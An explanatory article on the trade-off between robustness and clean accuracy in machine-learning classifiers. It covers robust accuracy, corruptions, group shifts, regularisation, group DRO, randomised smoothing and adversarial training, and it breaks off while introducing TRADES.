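# Robustness against overall performance when reducing AI hazards, and why a model must be re-evaluated after each mitigation

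## What do robustness, performance and acceptance criteria mean?

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep doing its task well when its inputs differ from what its developers had in mind. The difference may come from an attacker, dust on a lens or patients at an unfamiliar hospital. Developers often raise robustness to make a system safer, but the same change frequently worsens the model's results on ordinary inputs, and it can disrupt properties the team had already tested. Judging such a change means identifying what improved and what got worse, which is difficult because "robustness" and "performance" each have several meanings.

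### Classifiers, loss and clean accuracy

Much of the research concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In a hypothetical example, a camera above a cutting machine sends its pictures to a classifier with two classes, "person near" and "clear". The machine stops whenever the classifier outputs "person near".

Developers train such a classifier on examples rather than writing its rules by hand. They collect pictures labelled with their correct classes (the training data), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower a loss function. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, defines the loss as a penalty that is small when the model's output agrees with the true class and larger when it does not. The training loss is the average of this penalty over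 the training data, and training is the search for the numbers that make it as low as possible.

A low training loss does not guarantee good results on new pictures, because a model can fit accidental patterns in its training set. Regularisation is any constraint or penalty in training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. To estimate how well the model will do on new pictures, developers measure its loss on a separate set of examples, the test data, which they hold back from training. They would like to know the average loss over everything the system will ever meet, but they cannot compute it. The estimate from the test data is only as good as the resemblance between the test pictures and the later ones. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on ordinary, undisturbed test inputs.

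### Three kinds of robustness

An adversarial disturbance is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that someone has computed to cause an error. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports on a standard, unprotected classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Its accuracy was 94.78% on unaltered pictures and 0% when an attack could change every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255.

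The measure behind that second figure is robust accuracy, the share of correct answers when each input may undergo any disturbance up to a stated limit, which the literature writes as ε (epsilon). Let d(x) be the size of the smallest disturbance that makes the model's answer on input x wrong, with d(x) = 0 if the answer is wrong already. Then, in the form that Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use,

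$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{number of test inputs } x \text{ with } d(x) > \varepsilon}{\text{number of test inputs}}$$

Suppose a test set has five pictures, with d equal to 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10. At ε = 0 four of the five count, so the result is 80%, which is the clean accuracy. The result falls to 40% at ε = 5 and 20% at ε = 8. A second model with distances 0, 0, 7, 7 and 7 is worse at ε = 0 (60%), better at ε = 5 (still 60%) and worse again at ε = 8 (0%). Rankings of real models also depend on the limit. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, scores them at one fixed limit. When Scionis and colleagues varied the limit, nearly every model changed rank, and 17 of those for CIFAR-10 moved by five places or more under one way of measuring size. The limit can apply to the number of pixels changed or to the change in any single pixel, and a model that withstands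 many faint changes may fail under a few strong ones. A robust accuracy therefore means little unless it is reported with its limit and its measure of size.

It also needs the name of the attack. Nobody can try every disturbance within the limit, so testers run attack programs and count an input as safe when the programs find no error. A stronger attack might find one, so any figure obtained this way is an upper bound on robustness, as Salvatore and colleagues note. They used AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that many studies share.

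Robust accuracy combines the errors a model already makes with those an attack causes. An input that the model already gets wrong counts as a failure before any attack begins, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) therefore separately reports the share of correct answers that the attack overturns. A model with 90% clean accuracy that loses a third of its correct answers has 60% robust accuracy. So does a model with 60% clean accuracy that loses none, although the two models are very different for most purposes.

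Unlike attacks, natural corruptions such as sensor noise, fog, blur and heavy image compression degrade a picture without anyone intending an error. A common test is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 such corruptions to pictures from 1,000 object classes. According to *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026), the corruptions fall under noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, and each comes at five severities. Results differ greatly between corruptions. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model from 2021 that matches images with text, reached 55.0% accuracy under changed brightness, 37.0% in fog and 13.0% under Gaussian noise, a random speckle. In the same comparison, TDA, a method for adjusting CLIP during use, raised the average over all 15 corruptions from 25.7% to 25.8%, but this small gain hides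 a drop in accuracy under Gaussian noise from 13.0% to 9.6%.

When the population changes, each input may be clear and only the source or the mix of inputs is new. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives the example of tissue images, with training images from three hospitals and test images from a fourth. A model may have learned to rely on how a laboratory stains its slides, and that cue can fail elsewhere. The problem can also arise within a single dataset. In a set of celebrity portraits with very few blond men, models that should recognise blond hair typically come to rely on gender instead and make errors on the blond men. For such cases researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst.

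A change in the proportions of different groups in the data can be enough to lower a model's overall accuracy. In a draft standard on assessing the robustness of neural networks, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) describes a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women and then used where 80% of the speakers are men. Suppose it gets 88% of the men's sentences right and 96% of the women's. Its overall accuracy then drops from 92% to 89.6%, although neither the model nor any recording has changed.

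How much a model's performance will drop in a new population is hard to predict. In *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that build medical prediction models, the sepsis models kept only 41–63% of their score at a new hospital. Models for another hospital task kept almost all of their score when moved to new hospitals.

Robustness to one kind of disturbance is weak evidence of robustness to others. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) notes that image features easily upset by tiny adversarial changes need not be fragile under noise or blur, so the study tests for both. Liu constructs cases in which training a model against one type of noise makes it less robust against another. It is safer to name the disturbance than its category, because authors define the categories differently. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, put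 everything that arises without an attacker under "natural robustness", while the survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) classes rain and lighting as changes of distribution and lists sensor noise separately.

### What "overall performance" can mean

The word "performance" is also ambiguous, partly because two professions use it. arc42, a reference site for software architects, quotes a draft international standard which says that software engineers typically use it to mean how fast and efficiently a program runs, while in AI it typically means how well a system does its task. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, a draft European standard on the quality of AI systems, uses "functional correctness" for right answers and "performance efficiency" for time, resources and capacity. A safety measure can worsen one without affecting the other, for instance when a second model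 checks every output of the first and doubles the running cost.

In research papers, "overall performance" most often means average accuracy, which can be very misleading when one class is rare. If a person is near the cutting machine in 1 picture out of 100, a classifier that labels every picture "clear" has a clean accuracy of 99% but never detects a person.

A system's usefulness depends on which errors it makes, and recall and precision reflect different kinds of error. For the camera, recall is the share of real approaches that it detects, and precision is the share of its alarms that a person triggered. Raising one often lowers the other. Tamponi and colleagues compare two systems to show that the right balance depends on the use. A filter that selects videos for children should have high precision, since leaving out some harmless videos does less damage than showing a harmful one.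 A shop that wants to catch most thieves may prefer high recall and accept false alerts.

### Hazard, risk and acceptance at the cutting machine

A hazard is a potential source of harm. For the camera, the hazard is a missed person, meaning someone within reach of a moving blade whom the classifier fails to report. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A mitigation is a change to a model, or to the system around it, made to reduce a particular risk. The team could retrain the classifier on dusty pictures, lower the confidence threshold at which it reports a person, or put up a fence and leave the software unchanged. Residual risk is the risk that remains after a mitigation.

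In an invented example, the camera's original model misses 40 of every 1,000 people who approach in dusty air, and it stops the machine needlessly twice a shift. This model, without the mitigation, is the baseline model, which the team uses to measure how much any change worsens performance. After retraining, the camera misses 10 people in 1,000 but stops the machine needlessly twelve times a shift.

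Each needless stop lowers performance in the ordinary sense, because the machine produces nothing while it stands still. Needless stops also affect safety, because staff who have to restart a machine twelve times a shift have a reason to switch the camera off, and a camera that is off detects no one. If it is off for 5% of approaches, the share of missed people becomes 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or just under 6%. The old model, left running, missed 4%. If staff switch the new camera off for more than about 3% of approaches, they are in more danger than they were with the old model.

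An acceptance criterion is a measurable condition that a team sets before testing and that a system must meet for release or continued use. Here the team might set three:

- at most 10 missed people per 1,000 approaches, in air of a stated dustiness;
- at most 4 needless stops per shift;
- a stop signal within a tenth of a second.

The baseline model meets the criterion for needless stops but fails the one for missed people. The retrained model meets the criterion for missed people but fails the one for needless stops, so neither model is acceptable. Nobody knows yet whether the retrained model is fast enough. Its speed also affects safety, because each extra tenth of a second of delay brings a person walking at 1.5 metres a second 15 centimetres closer to the blade.

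The ISO draft requires organisations to set the threshold before the assessment, based on the task and its context, and to justify the choice in writing. Otherwise, a team could look at the results first and choose a threshold that its system passes.

### Stable and still wrong

One draft standard describes robustness as maintaining a level of performance, the other as maintaining a level of functional correctness. *Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, reproduces a 2010 definition that requires a system to "function correctly" despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. The drafts' wording is more realistic for machine learning, where no model is right every time, but it doesn't specify how high the level has to be. Under one method in the ISO draft, a system is robust if its accuracy drops by less than a threshold between normal conditions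 and disturbance. With a threshold of two percentage points, a model that falls from 60% to 59% passes, while one that falls from 95% to 90% fails despite being far more accurate in both conditions. A limit on the drop therefore has to be combined with a minimum accuracy.

Stability is an even weaker property. ISO defines it as unchanged output under specified disturbances and does not require the original output to be correct. Liu gives the two ideas separate formulas: the probability that the answer on the disturbed input matches the true class, which corresponds to robust accuracy, and the probability that it matches the model's own earlier answer. The classifier that always reports "clear" scores 100% on the second measure under any dust, fog or attack. A model should also change its output when the true class changes, even if the input barely does, for example when a person has stepped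 into the danger zone in the second of two nearly identical pictures.

In a critique of European law and the standards meant to support it, Tamponi and colleagues argue that "robustness" is too vague to test until someone states a context. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of robustness from high-risk systems but gives no metrics or thresholds, and the one international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted gives only a general overview of methods for neural networks. They ask for two specifications, robustness *of what* (which aspect of performance must hold steady) and robustness *to what* (which disturbances it must withstand), and say that both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

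Their best evidence is a pair of very similar published studies, both on neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the kidney cancer study, the researchers were concerned about tampering with digital slides, so they ran six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each. In the other study, on signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, the researchers trained on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested on American ones. Each group could call its result a robustness assessment, but a hospital could learn little from either result about the danger the other group had examined.

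The ISO draft, dated December 2025, partly addresses the complaint. It requires an organisation to document the intended domain of use, the unusual conditions it has in mind and, where the method calls for it, how it expects the system to behave under disturbance. The draft sets no numerical limits, so the organisation must still decide and defend, for example, how many people per thousand a system at a cutting machine can tolerably fail to detect.

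## Why can regularisation make a model more robust but less accurate?

The accidental patterns that a model picks up from its training data are often fragile. In the cutting-machine pictures, one might be a reflection that happened to appear whenever someone stood near the blade, and a little dust on the lens can remove it. Regularisation limits how much a model can depend on such details, so it often makes the model both more accurate on new pictures and more robust to disturbances. Beyond a certain strength, however, it also keeps the model from using details that matter. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for signal-processing engineers, lists regularisation as a robust training technique and poorer performance under the expected conditions as a drawback of robustness.

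### What each method restrains

A weight penalty restrains the size of the model's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. It does so by adding a term to the training loss, usually in one of two forms:

$$\text{L1: } \text{loss} + \lambda\sum_i |w_i| \qquad\qquad \text{L2: } \text{loss} + \lambda\sum_i w_i^2$$

The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. An L1 penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is, so it removes many features from the model. An L2 penalty pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so it shrinks large weights and leaves many small ones. The pull is 30 times stronger on a weight of 3 than on a weight of 0.1. Developers of neural networks often call the L2 penalty weight decay.

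Dropout limits how much a network depends on any one of its internal units. At each training step it switches off a random share of the units, so the network learns to reach the right answer without them. All units are active again after training.

Early stopping limits how far the weights can move from their starting values. Training makes many passes, or epochs, over the data, and networks tend to learn broad patterns in the early passes and the peculiarities of single examples in later ones. Developers track the loss on held-out examples and keep the version from before that loss began to rise.

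Developers can also add fresh random noise to each input every time the training algorithm uses it, while leaving the label unchanged. This restrains how sharply the answer can change near a training example. For a linear model with squared error, a short calculation gives the exact effect. If the noise n has mean zero and variance σ² in each feature, independently, then on average

$$\bigl(y - w\cdot(x+n)\bigr)^2 = (y - w\cdot x)^2 + \sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2$$

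Training with noise is then the same, on average, as training with an L2 penalty of strength σ². In a deep network, this is only approximately true, and only when the noise is small.

### From a disturbed input to a penalty on weights

The link between weights and robustness is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which computes the sum w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and outputs "positive" if the sum is above zero. If y is +1 for a positive case and −1 for a negative one, the margin y(w·x) is above zero exactly when the classifier is right.

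Now suppose every feature may move by up to ε. A move of δᵢ in feature i changes the margin by y wᵢ δᵢ. The most harmful move is a full ε in the direction that lowers the margin, and it costs ε|wᵢ|. All the features can move at once, so the losses add up:

$$\text{worst-case margin} = y(w\cdot x) - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

Training for the worst case means using this reduced margin in the loss, which penalises large weights. The deduction has the same form as an L1 penalty because the limit applies to each feature separately. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding formula for other limits. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole disturbance (the square root of the sum of its squared parts), the deduction becomes ε times the Euclidean length of the weights, which an L2 penalty also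 restrains.

Take ε = 0.5 and two positive cases, A = (1, 0.2) and B = (−0.1, 0.6). The table compares three pairs of weights.

| Weights | Margin of A | Margin of B | Deduction | Worst case for A | Worst case for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| (1, 1) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

With weights (1, 3), the classifier gets both cases right when the inputs are undisturbed and both wrong in the worst case. With weights (1, 0), it gets A right and B wrong either way. Changing the weights from (1, 3) to (1, 0) therefore lowers clean accuracy from 100% to 50% and raises robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 from 0% to 50%. This happens because the second feature is the only evidence that B is positive, but its value of 0.6 is only slightly larger than the disturbance. The classifier needs a weight of 3 to use that feature,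 and that weight triples the effect of any disturbance to it on every input.

The weights in the middle row, (1, 1), get both cases right without a disturbance and still get A right in the worst case, so they match the better of the other two pairs on each measure. Reducing the second weight from 3 to 1 loses no correct answers, but reducing it to 0 loses one. Whether such a compromise exists depends on ε. At ε = 0.9, any two weights that keep A right in the worst case get B wrong even without a disturbance. In their much larger statistical model, Tanner and colleagues likewise find that training can defend some directions in the data without losing accuracy, while defending others reduces it.

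A classifier's robustness depends on how much margin it gets per unit of weight, not on small weights alone. If a team divides both weights by ten, the margins and the deduction shrink together and every answer stays the same. A weight penalty improves the ratio of margin to weight because common loss functions also penalise small margins, so training favours features that yield a large margin for little weight.

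### The proofs for support vector machines and the lasso

In the derivation above, the deduction is part of each example's loss, whereas an ordinary penalty is added to the sum of the losses. Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor proved that, for two widely used linear methods, using an ordinary penalty also amounts to training for a worst case, though a different one.

A support vector machine is a linear classifier that charges each training example the hinge loss: nothing if the margin is at least 1, and otherwise the shortfall. Let b be a constant that the classifier adds to its sum. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that the following two problems have the same solution:

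$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\| \le c}\ \sum_i \max\bigl[1 - y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b),\,0\bigr]$$

$$\min_{w,b}\ \Bigl\{ c\,\|w\| + \sum_i \max\bigl[1 - y_i(w\cdot x_i+b),\,0\bigr] \Bigr\}$$

The first uses no penalty and trains the model against an opponent who may shift the training examples. The second is ordinary training with a penalty on the length of the weight vector.

The proof requires that no linear classifier gets all the training examples right. Shifting an example by δᵢ raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖‖δᵢ‖, so the opponent can add at most c‖w‖ in total. The opponent reaches that maximum by using the whole budget on an example the classifier already gets wrong, where all the movement adds to the loss. Without such an example, some of the movement might not add to the loss, and the penalty would then be larger than the loss the opponent could add.

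The budget c covers all the training examples together. With 1,000 examples, the opponent could move each one by only a thousandth of c on average. If each example could move by the full c, the total could reach 1,000c and the matching penalty could be up to 1,000 times larger, which Xu and colleagues consider far too cautious. The robust accuracy described in the previous section allows the full disturbance on every input, so it measures much stronger protection than an ordinary support vector machine comes with.

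The lasso is linear regression with an L1 penalty, and it predicts a number instead of a class. In *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), the three researchers arrange the training data in a table X with one column per feature, and let an opponent alter column j by a disturbance of length up to cⱼ. For any weights w, the largest possible error is then

$$\|y - Xw\| + \sum_j c_j |w_j|$$

where y is the list of true values. With the same cⱼ for every feature, and after the usual scaling of the columns, minimising this expression gives the lasso. (The standard lasso squares the first term, which changes only the value of the penalty strength.) The result also explains why the lasso sets so many weights to exactly zero: a feature earns a weight only if it stays relevant under every disturbance the opponent may choose.

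A training method is stable if its result changes little when one example is removed from the training set. The same paper shows that a method that produces many zero weights cannot be stable in this sense. Although the lasso resists noise in its features, a team that retrains it on slightly different data may therefore get a model that uses different features.

In both theorems, the choice of penalty depends on the size and shape of the disturbances. A penalty on Euclidean length suits disturbances that are equally likely in all directions. Xu and colleagues suggest checking this by splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and measuring the differences. However, the theorems concern linear models and training loss, and do not show how the penalty affects accuracy on clean data.

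### Why some shrinkage helps and more hurts

Suppose the best weight for a feature is t. A team estimates it from a limited training set. The estimate is right on average, but it would vary from one training set to another with variance v. Now the team multiplies the estimate by a factor c between 0 and 1, which is a simple model of what a weight penalty does. The average squared error becomes

$$c^2 v + (1-c)^2 t^2$$

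The first term is the remaining random error, and the second is the systematic error from making the weight too small. With t = 1 and v = 0.25:

- c = 1 gives 0.25 + 0 = 0.25
- c = 0.8 gives 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20
- c = 0.4 gives 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40

A little shrinkage removes more random error than it adds in systematic error. The error is lowest at c = t²/(t² + v), which is 0.8 here. At c = 0.6 the error is back to 0.25, and any further shrinkage gives a larger error than no shrinkage.

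Unlike the error on ordinary inputs, sensitivity to disturbance keeps falling as c decreases to 0. If the feature moves by ε, the model's output moves by ε times the size of the weight, so it moves half as far at c = 0.4 as at c = 0.8. A team tuning for ordinary inputs would stop at c = 0.8, but a team worried about large disturbances has reason to lower c further, even though each further reduction in sensitivity raises the error on ordinary inputs.

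The best penalty strength also depends on the amount of data. With 25 times as many examples, v drops to 0.01 and the best factor rises to 0.99. Keeping the old factor of 0.8 would give an error of about 0.046, more than four times the error of 0.01 without shrinkage. A penalty that improved accuracy on a small dataset can therefore reduce it on a large one, so a team that collects more data has to tune the strength again.

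### Strong penalties and the worst group

Modern neural networks often have enough weights to fit every training example perfectly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied what this does to small groups. They used three datasets, each with a misleading cue:

- Waterbirds consists of 4,795 training pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. 95% of the waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 pictures show a waterbird on land.
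- CelebA is the collection of celebrity portraits with few blond men, 1,387 among 162,770.
- MultiNLI contains 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut.

The researchers compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. Group DRO needs a group label for each training example. For the two image datasets, they trained ResNet50, a standard image network, with its default L2 penalty of 0.0001 and then with a higher penalty of 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

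| Training and penalty | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Ordinary, strong | 95.7 | 21.3 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| Group DRO, default | 97.4 | 76.9 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Group DRO, strong | 96.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 | 86.7 |

With the default penalty, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. The network already fitted every group's training examples, so there was little loss to redistribute, and the failures appeared only on new pictures. The strong penalty made a perfect fit impossible, so the network had to fit some examples less well. Under ordinary training these were the rare groups, because they contribute little to the average loss, while group DRO kept the loss on those groups lower.

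The second row shows the danger of using a strong penalty on its own. On CelebA, it lowered worst-group accuracy by more than three points but raised average accuracy by a point, so a developer who looked only at the average would have recorded an improvement.

With early stopping, group DRO also had higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training. After one epoch, group DRO reached 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, while ordinary training reached 6.7% and 25.0%. A stronger L2 penalty did not help on MultiNLI, but when training stopped after three epochs, group DRO reached 77.7% and ordinary training reached 66.0%.

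With the best settings Sagawa and colleagues found for each method, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points. On Waterbirds, this more than doubled the average error rate, from 3.0% to 6.5%.

Later work found a much smaller advantage for group DRO. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, including the penalty strength. They ran each combination five times and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Ordinary training reached 79.7% on CelebA and 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with the 47.8% and 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues had measured at best. Group DRO's lead fell to about 7 points on CelebA and less than 2 on Waterbirds, and stayed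 near 10 only on MultiNLI. Discarding examples until all groups were the same size worked almost as well as group DRO across four datasets (78.8% against 80.5% on average) and took about a seventh of the time.

Group labels mattered most for choosing the settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of using group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by about 15 points, both for ordinary training and for group DRO. The regularisation strength that gives the best average accuracy can therefore be a poor choice for the group most at risk.

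More recent studies try to target the penalty more precisely. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses a simplified model in which worst-group error depends on the balance between misleading features and the features that define the class. An ordinary weight penalty shrinks both, which helps to explain its mixed record. The paper proposes a penalty that targets the balance instead. *Elastic Representation* (2025) penalises the network's internal representation of an image. On CelebA, accuracy on the blond groups rose steadily with the strength of this penalty and eventually exceeded average accuracy. The method fails once the penalty outweighs the classification loss.

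*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied group DRO to classifiers that had already finished training, where the remaining loss was often too small to change the weights much. On one artificial dataset, where nearly all minority cases had been misclassified, group DRO corrected about half of them, but accuracy on the majority groups fell.

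Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, trained Llama language models to label messages between patients and clinicians with nine communication codes. On the three smaller models, standard group DRO lowered the F1 score for these codes (which combines precision and recall) by 1.9 points on average. Stronger regularisation, by contrast, lowered the loss on held-out data for all nine groups and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups from about 0.12 to 0.08. The training set had only 448 messages, and the shrinkage formula would also predict that a stronger penalty helps with so little data.

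### Noise while the model is in use

Randomised smoothing adds noise when the model classifies an input. The system makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most frequent answer. σ is a second setting that trades accuracy against robustness.

The vote comes with a guarantee. Let p be the probability, above one half, that a noisy copy receives the winning class. Then no disturbance with a Euclidean length below

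$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. To see where the formula comes from, imagine a flat boundary between two classes at distance R from the input. The share of noisy copies on the input's side is Φ(R/σ), and solving for R gives the formula. A shift by R would put the input on the boundary and split the vote evenly. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, rules out any other shape of boundary for which a shorter shift would be enough.

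More noise raises σ, which increases R, but it usually lowers p, which reduces R. In an invented example, the model labels 99% of the noisy copies correctly at σ = 0.25, 95% at σ = 0.5 and 70% at σ = 1. The guaranteed distances are 0.58, 0.82 and 0.52. At σ = 1.5, only 45% of the copies get the right label, so with two classes the system gives the wrong answer even to an undisturbed input.

As the noise increases, clean accuracy falls first for classes that occupy small regions. If the correct class extends only one unit to either side of an input along one feature, 95% of the noisy copies stay inside the region at σ = 0.5, but slightly fewer than half do at σ = 1.5. Developers can reduce this loss by training the model on noisy inputs as well.

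Smoothing gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack program can give only an upper bound. To find the lower bound, a tester counts the inputs that the system gets right with a guaranteed distance R of at least ε. The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same within that distance, so a wrong answer can also have a large R.

A tester can't compute p exactly and has to estimate it from noisy copies, so the number of copies limits the R they can claim. Even if 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p exceeds 0.9999, which caps R at about 3.8σ. With 100 copies the cap drops to 1.5σ. The camera at the cutting machine has a tenth of a second to send its stop signal, so it may have time for only a few copies. The team would then need a higher σ to guarantee the same distance, and that would lower clean accuracy.

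## Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Weight penalties and random noise make a model less sensitive in general. Adversarial training is more direct. Developers alter the training inputs, within a limit, to cause the largest error, then train the model on the altered inputs. This usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and researchers disagree about whether it has to.

The loss is unavoidable when the best clean accuracy depends on evidence that a small disturbance can reverse, because no classifier can then have both the best clean accuracy and the best robustness. In other cases, an accurate and robust classifier exists, but developers fail to find it because they have too little data, too small a model or an unsuitable training method. Proofs that the loss is unavoidable either use simplified data or assume a condition that is hard to check for photographs. Experiments on common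 image datasets have shown that part of the loss was avoidable, but how much of the rest is avoidable remains an open question.

### Training against the worst disturbance

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ (theta) with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training puts a second search inside the first, in the form used by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*:

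$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta)$$

The inner maximum is the largest loss that a disturbance δ of size up to ε can cause on an example while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum then looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. For a linear classifier, the worst disturbance follows from a short formula. For a neural network there is no such formula, so developers search for it with a procedure called projected gradient descent. For each small batch of pictures, training proceeds as follows:

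1. Start from the original pictures or from slightly altered copies.
2. Compute, for every pixel, whether a higher or a lower value would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the harmful direction, and cut back any total change larger than ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, and go on to the next batch.

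In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) searched for the worst disturbance to the small CIFAR-10 pictures in ten steps of 0.007, with a limit of 0.031. Colour values ran from 0 to 1, so the limit is about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Every step requires a calculation through the whole network, and by their estimate adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. The search can also miss the worst disturbance, and the model then trains against a weaker one than the formula describes.

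### One strong feature and 400 weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which no training method can avoid the loss of accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the many weak features is the label multiplied by a small positive number, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

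A single weak feature with an average of 0.2 is unreliable because its noise has a standard deviation of 1, five times the signal. Averaging 400 such features divides the noise by √400 = 20, so its standard deviation drops to 0.05 while the signal stays at 0.2. The signal is then four standard deviations from zero, and the average has the correct sign in about 99.997% of cases.

An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.4 can shift all the weak features against the label. This changes their average from 0.2 to −0.2, and the classifier that uses them gets nearly every answer wrong. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong feature, whose value is +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

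A compromise between the two classifiers doesn't help much. In 5% of cases the strong feature is wrong, and a classifier can get those cases right only by following the weak features instead. However, an attacker can make any of the other 95% look exactly like one of these exceptions by reversing its weak features. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least four fifths of the exceptions right. Under attack it will then get at least four fifths of the other cases wrong, which leaves a robust accuracy of at most 19%. In general, if p is the reliability of the strong feature and the clean error is at most e, then

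$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 95% clean accuracy can have at most 95%. This limit applies to every classifier, even with unlimited data, so the loss of accuracy is unavoidable in this task. Tsipras and colleagues also showed that ordinary training produces a fragile classifier. With these numbers, an ordinarily trained support vector machine has over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% accuracy under attack, whereas minimising the worst-case loss gives 95% on both.

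The proof requires a strong feature that is sometimes wrong, weak features that are useful only in combination, and a disturbance at least twice the weak features' average. Real pictures may have some of this structure. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one ignored them. When they trained ordinary classifiers on only the most correlated pixels and then added weaker ones, accuracy rose and robustness fell. This makes the mechanism plausible for real data, but it doesn't prove that a better classifier for digits is impossible.

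### What TRADES buys with each point of accuracy

Zhang and colleagues split the errors under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any disturbance. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the line where its answer changes. An attacker can push these inputs across the boundary. Moving the boundary away from the data can reduce boundary error, but it may put some inputs on the wrong side.

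Their example of a conflict is a line from 0 to 1 on which the correct label alternates in strips of width ε. A classifier that reproduces the strips has no natural error, but every input is within reach of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary, and its natural and robust errors are both 50%. The conflict arises because the disturbance can move an input into a strip where the other label is correct. Most research on images uses disturbances that people can barely see, which are not supposed to change what a picture shows.

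From this split, Zhang and colleagues derived a training method called TRADES, which minimises the average of

$$L\bigl(f(x),\,y\bigr) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(f(x),\,f(x')\bigr)$$

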